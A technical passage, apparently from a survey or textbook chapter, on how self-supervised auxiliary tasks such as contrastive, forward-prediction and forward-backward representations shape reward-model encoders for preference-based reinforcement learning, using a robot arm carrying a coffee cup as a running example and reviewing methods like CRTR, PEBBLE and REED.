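Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, found a more severe case in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze. Each trajectory in the data had its own maze, and the negatives came from other trajectories and therefore from other mazes. The encoder soon picked the right partner almost every time by matching the walls, and its representations formed a tight cluster for each maze. The distance between two representations was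 only weakly related to the number of moves separating the states.

Their remedy, CRTR, changes only how batches are built. Each trajectory contributes several pairs instead of one, so some negatives come from the same trajectory. With two pairs per trajectory and a batch of 512, each state has one negative from its own trajectory and 510 from other trajectories. As in the worked example, a single hard negative can still account for most of the push away from negatives.

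The formula for the best score shows what happens to the walls. If negatives come from some other distribution q(y | x) instead of p(y), the same derivation gives

f*(x, y) = ln( p(y | x) / q(y | x) ) + c(x)

When every negative comes from the same trajectory, the maze is certain under both p and q, so its ratio is 1 and it adds nothing to the score. Ziarko and colleagues write this in terms of information. Let C be whatever stays constant during a trajectory, and suppose each state reveals it fully. Training with negatives that share C then maximises a lower bound on

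I(x; y) − I(y; C)

where I is mutual information. The subtraction removes any benefit from recording C. The choice of q needs some care, since *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) shows that with a freely chosen q, the loss no longer gives a valid bound on I(x; y).

CRTR was among the best methods on all five puzzles the team tested. The team also tried solving puzzles without search, by always moving to the neighbouring state closest to the solution in the representation. The table shows the average number of moves.

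| Method | Rubik's Cube | 15-puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| CRTR | 448.7 | 82.4 |
| Negatives from other trajectories only | 1,830.3 | 119.5 |
| Supervised prediction of the distance | Failed | 1,054.3 |

CRTR solved every Rubik's cube without search, though no cube needs more than 26 moves. In Sokoban it rarely succeeded without search, probably because a badly placed box can make the puzzle unsolvable. On recordings of a simulated robot hand, distance in the representation had a rank correlation with time of above 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the standard method.

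Negatives from the same trajectory work best in moderation. Ziarko and colleagues found that using only these negatives made performance worse. Two pairs per trajectory helped in every environment they tested, but using many more pairs often hurt performance. Adding separate hard negatives to the loss also worked poorly. In an ordinary batch, every negative is also another state's positive partner, and training pulls the two together. Separate negatives have no such partner, so training can push them arbitrarily far away.

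*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses the repeated trajectories for robots that explore without rewards, and reports additional gains in a simulated humanoid maze and a difficult bin-picking task for a robot arm. *The Shape of Time* (2026) trains a video-language model with negatives made by disturbing the timing of the same video. Using sixteen of these negatives per example gave better overall results than using four or eight.

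### The cup loses its coffee

The cup's fullness doesn't change during a trip, so it is part of C, along with the wall colour. With only same-trip negatives, the wall colour's contribution to the best score falls from 2.77 to 0, and fullness's contribution falls from 0.69 to 0. Nothing in the method separates fullness, which people care about, from wall colour, which they don't. This does little harm in Sokoban, where the aim was to measure progress through a given maze. In a reward model, though, losing fullness removes a distinction that the laptop's owner relies on.

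The encoder may drop fullness even though the loss does not penalise it directly. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied contrastive goal-reaching with representations of fixed length. A component that all the representations share takes up some of that length without lowering the loss, and they proved, under simplifying assumptions, that training removes it. Fullness resembles such a component within a batch from a single trip, although it differs from one batch to the next.

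With mixed batches like those in CRTR, recording fullness helps somewhat, because most of the negatives still come from other trips. Recording the wall colour helps more, because it rules out 15 of every 16 random negatives, while fullness rules out half.

The table shows, for each source of negatives, which features should help to find the partner. These are expectations from the formula for the best score, not measurements.

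| Source of negatives | Tilt and arm position | Fullness | Wall colour | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other trips, in other rooms | Help, but often unnecessary | Helps, but often unnecessary | Helps | Helps |
| The same trip | Help | No help | No help | Helps |
| Other trips in the same room, at the same point in the film | Help | Helps | No help | No help |

Negatives from the same trip don't remove the film from the representation, because the film changes during the trip and can indicate how much time has passed. The last row has the pattern that a reward learner needs. Getting that pattern requires no preference labels if the robot's logs record the room and the time in the film, but the designer has to decide in advance that neither matters. People could also pick the negatives themselves, though this would take them time.

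Longer recordings are another solution, because C contains only what stays constant within a trajectory. If a robot works in one room all morning and the whole morning counts as one trajectory, people will fill and empty the cup several times while the wall stays the same colour. A frame from an hour later, with the arm in the same place but the cup empty, is then a hard negative that the encoder can't rule out by the wall's colour.

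## How can auxiliary tasks be chosen before the reward is known?

An encoder for preference learning should keep every distinction that some plausible reward depends on and drop the rest, but the designer has to choose the encoder's training tasks before anyone has stated a preference.

How hard this is depends on which rewards count as plausible. Suppose the cup's clearance from the laptop has ten levels, its tilt has ten, and the cup is either full or empty. That makes 200 situations, and an encoder that must work for every reward based on these three concepts must distinguish all of them. An encoder that must work for every possible reward must also distinguish 16 wall colours and 1,000 film scenes, for a total of 3.2 million situations.

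If the reward is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, expressing every reward over 200 situations takes 200 outputs. Three are enough if people's rewards combine only clearance, tilt, and tilt multiplied by fullness. The system needs fewer labels when there are fewer outputs, so it helps to rule out some rewards in advance. But if the designer rules out a reward that somebody turns out to have, the system can't learn that person's preferences.

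### Images alone don't single out the concepts

A *disentangled* representation has one output for each independent aspect of the scene. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee one from unlabelled images without assumptions about both the model and the data. Without such assumptions, an encoder cannot be relied on to discover these aspects by itself, which would have removed the need to choose auxiliary tasks.

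For example, suppose clearance c and tilt t vary independently across images, each following a standard bell curve, and plot every image as a point (c, t). The points form a round cloud. Now rotate each point around the centre by an angle of 2r radians, where r is its distance from the centre, and call the new coordinates u and v. This leaves the distribution of points exactly the same. A program that samples c and t and renders the scene therefore produces the same images, equally often, as one that samples u and v, undoes the rotation to get c and t, and renders the scene. No number of images can show which pair is the real one, even though changing u alone changes both the clearance and the tilt.

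Rotating all the points by the same angle would do no harm, because every weighted sum of c and t is also a weighted sum of the rotated coordinates. After the swirl, u and v together still contain all the information about clearance, but a linear probe for clearance would score an R-squared of only 0.16.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image collections, using six methods, six settings for each and 50 random starting points. The method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement, and the method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. More disentangled representations also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples that later tasks needed. A reward learner can therefore work without full disentanglement,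 as long as a weighted sum of the representation's features can recover the concepts.

Locatello and colleagues suggest interaction and the order of events in time as ways around the impossibility. In the example, a command that tips the cup without moving it changes t but not c. In the swirled coordinates, the same command changes both u and v by amounts that depend on where the cup was. A learner that prefers simple effects can use this difference to tell the two pairs apart. A learner with a very flexible prediction network may fit both equally well, so learning from recordings requires some assumption about simplicity even when they include actions.

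### Which objectives keep enough for control

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, examined what different prediction targets guarantee when recordings include time and actions. Q(s, a) is the highest expected return the system can get after taking action a in state s. Their criterion lets a representation merge two states only if each action has the same Q in both, for every reward in a chosen set. They assumed perfect training and data that cover every state.

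In the table, I is mutual information and phi_t is the representation at step t.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Sufficient for every reward that depends on the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(phi_{t+1}; phi_t, a_t) | Yes |
| State-only | I(phi_{t+k}; phi_t) | No |
| Inverse | I(a_t; phi_{t+k}), given phi_t | No |

The forward objective works because future rewards depend on future states. A representation that preserves all the information in the current state about the next state, for each action, also preserves all its information about the return. The drawback is that the encoder must keep every predictable part of the scene. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no representation with less information could work for every reward.

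The state-only objective leaves out the action. In the counterexample, two states lead to the same two successors, but the action that reaches the reward from one state does not reach it from the other. If the data contain both actions equally often, the two states have the same distribution of next states, and an encoder can merge them without lowering the objective. A policy trained on the merged representation had a return of 0.5 out of a possible 1.0.

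For the inverse objective, the counterexample has two states from which the same actions lead to different places. The encoder can merge the starting states as long as each before-and-after pair still identifies the action, and the return is again 0.5. Also training the encoder to predict the current reward doesn't help if both starting states have the same reward. For example, a full cup and an empty one could have the same reward while both are upright and far from the laptop, since nothing has gone wrong yet.

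The same failures appeared in a video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. The team trained encoders on 50,000 random steps and froze them before training a policy. The inverse encoder recorded the fruit's position poorly, because the paddle's commands don't move the fruit. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that could catch fruit only when open. A single command sets the gripper regardless of its earlier position, and the state-only encoder's output predicted whether it was open only about as well as chance. The forward encoder worked in both versions. Coloured circles in the background, redrawn at random at every step, widened the gaps between the methods.

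An encoder trained with an insufficient objective can lose information, but it doesn't have to. Rakelly and colleagues therefore penalized the amount of information the inverse encoder kept, to keep it from simply storing the whole image.

A representation that is sufficient for control may still omit information that a reward model needs. Suppose the arm has a microphone, and the gripper squeaks at random moments whatever the arm does. A forward encoder can drop the squeak because it can't be predicted from the past and doesn't affect the future. This doesn't hurt control, since no policy can prevent the squeaks. But if people rate segments with squeaks lower, a reward model built on this encoder will fit their judgments as noise or wrongly attribute them to other features.

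Rakelly and colleagues point out that action-dependent rewards can also cause trouble in control. If people want the arm to flash a light whenever it squeaks, the best policy depends on the squeak, but the forward objective still doesn't train the encoder to record it.

### A background that moves on its own

The film is harder to handle than random flicker because it is partly predictable. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) use the term *exogenous noise* for anything that develops over time without affecting the system's state or responding to its actions. They ask what an encoder can learn from video alone, without a record of the actions.

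If the only noise is fresh at every moment, like flicker, both forward prediction and temporal contrastive learning recover the true state. The proof assumes that the videos cover every reachable state, that whoever acted in them didn't react to the noise, and that any two states lead to distinguishable futures. For forward prediction, the chance of misidentifying a state is then at most

(4 S³ H² / (η² β)) · √(ln(N/δ) / n)

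S is the number of states, H the length of a video, and n the number of videos. η is the probability of the rarest state, and β measures how different the futures of the two most similar states are. N is the number of combinations of encoder and prediction network that training chooses from. The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Bounds like this are usually pessimistic, but the dependence on η matters in the cup example because spills are among the rarest states in most recordings of a careful robot. If the rarest state becomes half as common, the same guarantee requires 16 times as many videos.

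The guarantee fails when there is exogenous noise. Misra and colleagues give a counterexample in which each image shows N × N identical mazes and the system controls only one. Without the actions, the video doesn't show which one, so the encoder has to record them all. With nine mazes and 100 positions in each, it must distinguish 10^18 combinations instead of 100 positions. They proved that, in general, no compact, frozen encoder trained on video alone can avoid this, however much video there is. Recordings that include actions make the same problems tractable.

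In their experiments, ten coloured diamonds drifted across the images of a simple maze and two shooting games. Temporal contrastive learning failed completely in the maze and the simpler shooting game, probably because the diamonds' movement was enough to identify which images belonged together. Forward prediction did better, since the player's position was more useful than the diamonds for predicting the next image, but its performance in the maze dropped sharply as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. The most reliable method was ACRO, which predicts an action from the observation before it and another several steps later.

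Misra and colleagues therefore recommend using actions to filter out the background, while Rakelly and colleagues warn that an encoder trained to predict actions loses information about the fruit. Both are right, because they make different assumptions about the reward. The fruit falls the same way whatever the paddle does, so it behaves like exogenous noise, except that the score depends on it. Misra and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the part of the state that isn't exogenous, which the recordings can't confirm.

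Whether the coffee counts as background depends on the recordings. If the arm never spills any, the cup's fullness is as unrelated to the commands as the wall colour is. If it sometimes does, fullness helps even an action-predicting encoder work out past commands over several steps. For example, if the table is still dry after five seconds, the arm can't have tilted a full cup steeply in that time, but it could have tilted an empty one.

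### Turning a set of rewards into a task

A more direct approach is to choose a set of rewards and train the encoder to predict the returns they would produce. The designer can draw rewards at random, compute the expected return from each state under some policy, and use these returns as targets for a single-layer head. A more cautious designer can choose the rewards adversarially, by searching for those whose returns the current representation predicts worst.

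Both versions depend on how often the system visits each state. The *successor measure* M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with a visit t steps ahead counting γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. The expected return is then a weighted sum:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′)

M depends on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward. Anyone who knows M can compute the return for any reward, so an encoder that compresses M well is useful for many rewards.

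To see what compression loses, take four states in a ring and a policy that steps left or right with equal chance, with a discount of 0.9. Starting from any state, the expected discounted number of visits is 3.13 to that state, 2.37 to each neighbour and 2.13 to the state opposite. For four reward patterns, M does nothing but multiply the pattern by a number, its eigenvalue:

| Reward on the four states | Eigenvalue |
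|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 10 |
| (+1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, +1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (+1, −1, +1, −1) | 0.526 |

Every reward on the ring is a mixture of these patterns. A representation with three entries has to drop one, and dropping the last causes the least error. For random rewards, the other three account for 99.7% of the squared returns. An adversary would choose the dropped pattern as the reward, and the last pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.526, compared with 1 or 10 for the others. Random and adversarial tasks therefore lead to the same encoder here.

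Removing the last pattern changes the visit counts only slightly, to 3 for the starting state, 2.5 for each neighbour and 2 for the opposite state. But for the reward (+1, −1, +1, −1), the return from the first state becomes 3 − 2.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 0, when it should be 0.526. The return from every other state is also 0, so this reward can't be distinguished from no reward.

The error would be much more serious if the system could also stay where it is. The best policy for this reward would then stay on a +1 state and collect a return of 10, but a system that relies on the three-entry representation would have no basis for staying there.

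Features that last longer get larger eigenvalues. If a feature's values at consecutive steps have a correlation of ρ, its eigenvalue is 1 / (1 − 0.9ρ). Fullness and wall colour, which are constant during a trip, get the maximum of 10, while random flicker gets 1. This method represents the coffee better than predicting actions does, but it still represents the film. If the film jumps to one of its other 999 scenes in 1% of steps, the scenes produce 999 separate patterns with an eigenvalue of about 9.2. Tilt, with a correlation of 0.9, gets only 5.3, so a representation with 100 entries would fill up with film scenes and leave tilt out.

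### Forward-backward representations

The ring has a fixed policy, but a useful system has to find the best policy for each new reward. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, do this by splitting the successor measure into two learned parts. The *backward* representation B(s′) describes a state as a destination. The *forward* representation F(s, a, z) describes where action a in state s leads if the system then follows policy π_z. The vector z stands for a task. Training makes their product match the successor measure of that policy:

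F(s, a, z) · B(s′) = M(s, a, s′) / p(s′)

where p(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the data. In matrix form, with p absorbed into B, this is M = FᵀB. Once a reward r is available, the system averages over the data to get the task vector, and Q follows:

z = E[B(s) · r(s)]

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · z

The policy π_z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. By the second equation, this number is the policy's own expected return for the reward r, so the policy always takes the best action according to its own returns and is therefore optimal. The system needs no further training or planning, only an average over data it already has.

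Training uses no rewards from the environment. The algorithm draws z at random, which amounts to training on random rewards, and adjusts F and B so that the visits predicted from one state agree with those predicted from the next. If the product of F and B is off by at most ε on average, the policy's return falls short of the best possible return by at most 3ε / (1 − γ) times the largest reward, which is 30ε times the largest reward when the discount γ is 0.9.

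Touati and Ollivier note that the system treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0, the same limitation as on the ring. They found that about 100 entries were enough for navigation.

They also offer a way to deal with the film. If the designer knows that the reward depends on only part of the state, B can take just that part as its input, and the guarantee still holds. F still takes the whole state, since the other parts may affect where the system ends up. For the robot arm, B might receive the joint angles and a force sensor reading, which reveals the weight of the coffee, but no camera image. The reward can then be any function of these inputs, so the designer only has to decide that the film is irrelevant, not how people value the rest.

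In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact solution with this method needs at least as many entries as there are combinations of state and action. With continuous states, that number is infinite. With fewer entries, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in Q. On the ring, for instance, multiplying the alternating reward by 1,000 raises the error from 0.526 to 526.

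They also found that the training target keeps changing, because the representations define the policies, and the policies determine the visits that the representations have to match. The usual proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once for each reward. In small test problems, its errors were 100,000 times smaller than those of the original method. Across ten simulated control domains, it improved performance on new rewards by 24% on average.

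However, an encoder trained on the visits of a single policy may neglect distinctions that become important only under a better one. In the ring example, the patterns that a small representation drops depend on the policy used to compute M. If the system always stayed put, all four patterns would have an eigenvalue of 10, and the alternating reward would matter as much as any other.

### Comparing reward-free objectives

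Successor measures are complicated to learn, so Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested whether next-state prediction would do as well. Their encoder predicts its own representations of the next five states. Even with a slowly updated target, the representations of different states became more alike during training. The team calls this a mild form of collapse, and it shrinks the set of rewards that a weighted sum can express. They therefore added a penalty:

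loss = prediction error + λ · ‖E[phi(s) phi(s)ᵀ] − I‖²

Here, I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero when every entry has the same average size and no two entries overlap. After training the encoder, the team froze it and used the forward-backward method to learn policies for many rewards.

They compared the method, RLDP, with the original forward-backward method (FB), another method based on successor measures (PSM), and an untrained encoder. The table shows average returns over four tasks for each simulated body, out of a maximum of 1,000.

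| Body | Untrained encoder | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point mass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
| Average | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

The three trained encoders are almost tied on average, but they differ widely on individual tasks. On the walker's flipping task, FB scored 977 and RLDP 493. On the quadruped's jumping task, RLDP scored 733 and FB 567. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee that an encoder will suit the eventual reward.

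RLDP had a clearer advantage on recordings that covered few kinds of behaviour, where it beat every other method on five of six tasks. Learning a successor measure for many policies requires estimates of what happens after actions that the recordings may not contain, whereas next-state prediction uses only the actions the robot took. Jajoo and colleagues also proved that a low training loss leads to a nearly optimal policy if the reward is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. Because the proof assumes this about the reward, a low loss is not evidence that the representation includes the coffee.

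Earlier results for next-state prediction were much worse. Yang and Nachum found in 2021 that predicting either raw states or representations performed poorly on simulated walking robots, even after extensive tuning. The mild collapse that Jajoo and colleagues describe may partly explain this, although the two teams tested different tasks.

Yang and Nachum also found that the best objective depends on how the representation is later used. Predicting actions and rewards helped when the robots later learned from rewards, but hurt when they later imitated experts. Several of the strongest objectives also used recorded rewards, which a preference learner doesn't have.

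### Choosing a task in practice

Designers can test an encoder without preference labels if they can name some concepts or rewards that people might care about. Rakelly and colleagues checked whether the frozen representation captured the fruit and the gripper by training a network to predict their positions from it. For the cup, a force sensor could provide the true fullness for training a linear probe, even if the encoder uses only images.

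In a related test, the designer writes down a few dozen plausible rewards, fits each as a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs, and checks what the fit leaves unexplained. On the ring, this would show that the three-entry representation explains none of the alternating reward. The test takes one linear regression per reward and doesn't require training a policy.

Average scores can hide the most important failures. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 in the 0.1% of frames that show a spill and otherwise varies with clearance, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A representation that records clearance but not spills still explains about 98% of the reward's variance. When Rakelly and colleagues trained networks to predict Q from frozen representations, sufficient and insufficient objectives gave about the same average error, but the insufficient ones led to worse policies. They suspect that small errors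 in a few states changed the behaviour. It is therefore safer to score rare and harmful states separately and to judge an encoder by the concept it captures worst.

The loss weights need similar care, and some of the tuning requires no labels. Rakelly and colleagues set the information penalty on their inverse encoder so that it removed as much information as possible without making the action predictions worse. Jajoo and colleagues detected the mild collapse by tracking how similar the representations of random states became. These checks show whether training works as intended, but not whether the encoder has kept information about the coffee.

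Jajoo and colleagues chose λ by comparing returns on known rewards. Even λ = 0.01 was significantly better than 0, and 1 worked best. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one, which suggests training each candidate from several random starting points.

Some researchers automate the choice. An outer loop proposes an auxiliary task or a set of weights, trains an encoder, measures how much reward the system then earns, and adjusts the proposal. Rakelly and colleagues mention work from 2019 that learns what the auxiliary tasks should predict. These methods normally rely on the main task's reward. Before people have stated any preferences, the outer loop can only use stand-in rewards supplied by the designer. If none of these depends on how full the cup is, a search that also favours small representations will produce an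 encoder that discards information about the coffee.

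## How many preference labels does label-free pretraining save?

When labels were scarce, next-state prediction cut the number needed on simulated walking robots by a factor of two to more than ten. The saving was smaller on simulated robot-arm tasks, and a change to the reward network explains it at least as well. These figures come from REED, whose experiments isolate the effect of next-state prediction fairly well. FB-PbRL earns much higher returns than its competitors from the same labels, but it pretrains a policy as well as an encoder, so its results are weaker evidence about reward features. In both studies, a program gave nearly all the labels.

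### Simulated teachers

Researchers measure the saving by training the same system with and without the auxiliary task, using many different numbers of labels and repeating each run several times. Collecting this many labels from people would take too long, so most researchers use a *simulated teacher*, a program that compares segments by the task's true reward. The learning system has no access to this reward, which the researchers use again at the end to score the policy.

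A teacher that always picks the higher return is unrealistic. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore proposed teachers with human-like faults, based on an extended Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β · R(A)) / (exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B)))

R(A) = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t

H is the number of steps in the segment, and r_t is the reward at step t. A large β makes the teacher consistent, and β = 0 makes it choose at random. A γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the segment.

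| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the higher return |
| Noisy | Chooses at random with the probabilities above, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Like the oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Declines pairs in which neither segment is good enough |
| Equal | Calls two segments equal if their returns are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9 |

The myopic teacher gives the first step of a 50-step segment only 0.6% as much weight as the last, so coffee spilled at the start would barely affect its preference. Lee and colleagues found that two leading methods performed fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistake teachers. They add one fault at a time and acknowledge that no single fault reproduces how people behave.

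A more serious limitation is that all six simulated teachers choose their labels using a programmed reward. In the walking tasks, that reward depends mainly on speed and posture, which an encoder must represent anyway to predict the next state. None of the teachers' labels depend on anything like the coffee, which people value but the encoder can easily miss. Simulated labels therefore test the auxiliary task under favourable conditions.

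### Exploring before the first question

Researchers also use the term "unsupervised pretraining" for a technique that doesn't train the reward model's encoder at all. An untrained robot moves at random, so a teacher's first comparisons are between two kinds of flailing. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, first train the policy to seek unfamiliar states, with the reward

r(s) = ln ‖s − s_k‖

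where s_k is the k-th nearest state among those already recorded. After about 10,000 steps of this, the recordings contain more varied movements and the teacher's answers are more informative. The reward model itself still starts from nothing. The technique improves the questions, not the features. It also has its own problem with the film, since every new scene would make the state unfamiliar.

PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from that experience. This significantly improved results on a simulated four-legged robot with 1,400 labels, and exploration improved them further. Lee and colleagues also acted as teachers themselves, training a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and the four-legged one to wave a leg with 200. Each took at most an hour of human time. They did not measure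 how many labels other people would need.

### REED

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) added next-state prediction to PEBBLE and called the result REED. Both methods in their main comparison explore first, so exploration can't explain the difference in their results.

REED encodes the state and the action separately and combines them into one representation, phi(s, a). From this, one linear layer predicts the representation of the next state and another computes the reward. After the initial exploration, training repeats four steps:

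1. Train the encoder on next-state prediction, using all the transitions recorded so far.
2. Pick the pairs of segments on which three copies of the reward model disagree most, and ask the teacher about them.
3. Fit the reward model to the labels, which also adjusts the encoder.
4. Train the policy on the new reward, which produces more recordings.

Only the first round of pretraining is strictly label-free, because labels also shape the encoder in later rounds. Most of the data is still unlabelled. Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps, while training the two-legged walker produces 500,000 steps.

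There are two versions of the prediction loss. Let ŷ be the predicted representation of the next state and y the actual one, which a stop-gradient holds fixed. The *distillation* version has no negatives:

loss = −cos(ŷ, y)

The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The *contrastive* version is a form of InfoNCE:

loss = −ln( exp(cos(ŷ, y)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(ŷ_k, y)/τ) )

The sum runs over the predictions ŷ_k in the batch, and τ is 0.005. At this τ, a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity changes the odds by a factor of 7.4, so the loss is sensitive to very small differences between candidates.

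Metcalf and colleagues divide the policy's true reward by that of a policy trained on the true reward, and average this ratio over training. The score therefore depends on how fast the policy learns as well as how good it becomes, and it can exceed 1. The table shows results with the oracle teacher and direct access to the simulator's state, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With distillation REED | With contrastive REED |
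|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Arm, pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.66 | Collapsed | 0.65 |
| Arm, sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 |
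| | 10,000 | 0.28 | Collapsed | 0.47 |

One entry is doubtful. For the four-legged robot with 50 labels, the paper's main table gives 0.31 for contrastive REED, but the appendix and abstract both give 0.83.

The abstract also states that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500 on all three walking and running tasks. Against PEBBLE, the table supports this only for the four-legged robot, where distillation REED scored 0.65 with 50 labels and PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500. PEBBLE's scores at other label counts give a better estimate of the saving. To match REED's performance with 50 labels, PEBBLE needed 250 to 500 labels on the walker (five to ten times as many), 500 to 1,000 on the four-legged robot (ten to twenty times as many, compared with distillation REED), and 100 to 200 on the cheetah (two to four times as many). These ranges are rough because the scores vary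 by about 0.2 between runs.

The advantage usually shrinks as labels accumulate. With 1,000 labels on the walker, PEBBLE scored 0.85 and both versions of REED scored 0.90. The saving in human time is also modest for a single task. At three to five seconds per answer, giving 50 labels instead of 500 saves one person 22 to 38 minutes. The saving would matter more if a robot had to learn the preferences of many users, or if each comparison took an expert several minutes.

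### Is it the dynamics that help?

An encoder might improve just from training on more data with an extra loss, whatever the task. To test this, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with matching each image to an altered copy of itself. This control also learns from all the recordings but contains no information about movement. The table shows scores for learning from camera images, averaged over five label counts from 50 to 1,000.

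| Task | PEBBLE | Matching images | Distillation REED | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Predicting the next state was better on average than matching images in all three tasks, most clearly with few labels. On the walker with 50 labels, matching images gave no improvement over PEBBLE's 0.06, while the two versions of REED scored 0.18 and 0.28. But the extra training accounts for part of REED's gain. On the four-legged robot, matching images gave more than half of REED's improvement, and on the cheetah with 250 labels it did as well as contrastive REED and better than the distillation version. Matching images also encodes only states, not actions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of predicting over time from the effect of including actions.

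The team also tested whether the gain came from a better reward or only from how the reward and the policy were learned together. They froze the finished reward models and trained policies on them from scratch. The policies trained on REED's rewards still did better than those trained on PEBBLE's, which suggests that the rewards themselves were better.

### Weaker results on manipulation

REED also changes the shape of the reward network, because it encodes states and actions separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues tested this change without the prediction task and concluded that it made no meaningful difference. That is true of the walker, where the new network scored 0.68 with 500 labels, slightly below PEBBLE's 0.74. It is not true of the button task:

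| Labels | PEBBLE | New network only | New network and contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The new network alone did better at every label count, so the prediction task appears to have hurt performance here. On the sweeping task, the new network alone scored higher with 2,500 labels (0.33, versus 0.21 for REED), but REED scored higher with 10,000 (0.47 versus 0.41).

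Metcalf and colleagues attribute the weak results on manipulation to slow dynamics. An arm moves little from one step to the next, and much of the scene doesn't move at all. The recorded states were so alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, that the distillation version collapsed, though the negatives in the contrastive version prevented this. With camera images, the average similarity was 0.7, neither version collapsed, and REED needed about a quarter of PEBBLE's labels on the button task. Part of that saving may come from the new network, which the team did not test alone on manipulation from images.

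The method also depends on varied recordings. When the team added REED to an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns more slowly, REED helped the four-legged robot but not the cheetah. On the walker with 200 labels, it lowered the score from 0.93 to about 0.8. The team suspects that the slower policy kept producing similar transitions, so the encoder overfitted to them.

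Other ways of using unlabelled recordings can also save labels. SURF, a 2022 method that predicts labels for unlabelled pairs, averaged 0.55 over the ten conditions in the main table, compared with 0.46 for PEBBLE and 0.64 for contrastive REED. It did slightly better than REED on the sweeping task.

### From a preference to a task vector

FB-PbRL, the method of Yang and colleagues, finishes pretraining before it uses any labels. It builds on the forward-backward representations of Touati and Ollivier, in which a known reward determines the task vector z, and z selects a pretrained policy. FB-PbRL has only preferences instead of a known reward, so it searches for the z that best explains them.

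The search uses the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the backward representation, r(s) = ψ · B(s), with unknown weights ψ. Let b be the average of B(s) over the k steps of a segment. The segment's return is then k times ψ · b. Setting the temperature to k cancels the factor k, so for a preferred segment with average b⁺ and a rejected one with average b⁻,

P(the preferred segment wins) = exp(ψ · b⁺) / (exp(ψ · b⁺) + exp(ψ · b⁻))

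To express this in terms of z, put the weighted sum into the formula for the task vector, which is an average over the recordings:

z = E[B(s) r(s)] = E[B(s) B(s)ᵀ] ψ = Hψ

H is a table of the average products of every two entries of B. The entries are *orthonormal* if each has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two different entries is 0. H is then the identity matrix, z equals ψ, and the preference loss becomes

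loss = −ln( exp(z · b⁺) / (exp(z · b⁺) + exp(z · b⁻)) )

This is a contrastive loss with two candidates. The task vector replaces the current observation, the preferred segment is its true partner, and the rejected segment is the only negative.

Pretraining includes a penalty that keeps B close to orthonormal. Without it, the search could select the wrong policy. Suppose B has one entry for clearance and one for tilt, with average squares of 1 and 4, and a person weights them 1 and −1. The correct task vector is (1, −4). A search that assumed z = ψ would find (1, −1), which selects the policy for someone who minds tilt a quarter as much.

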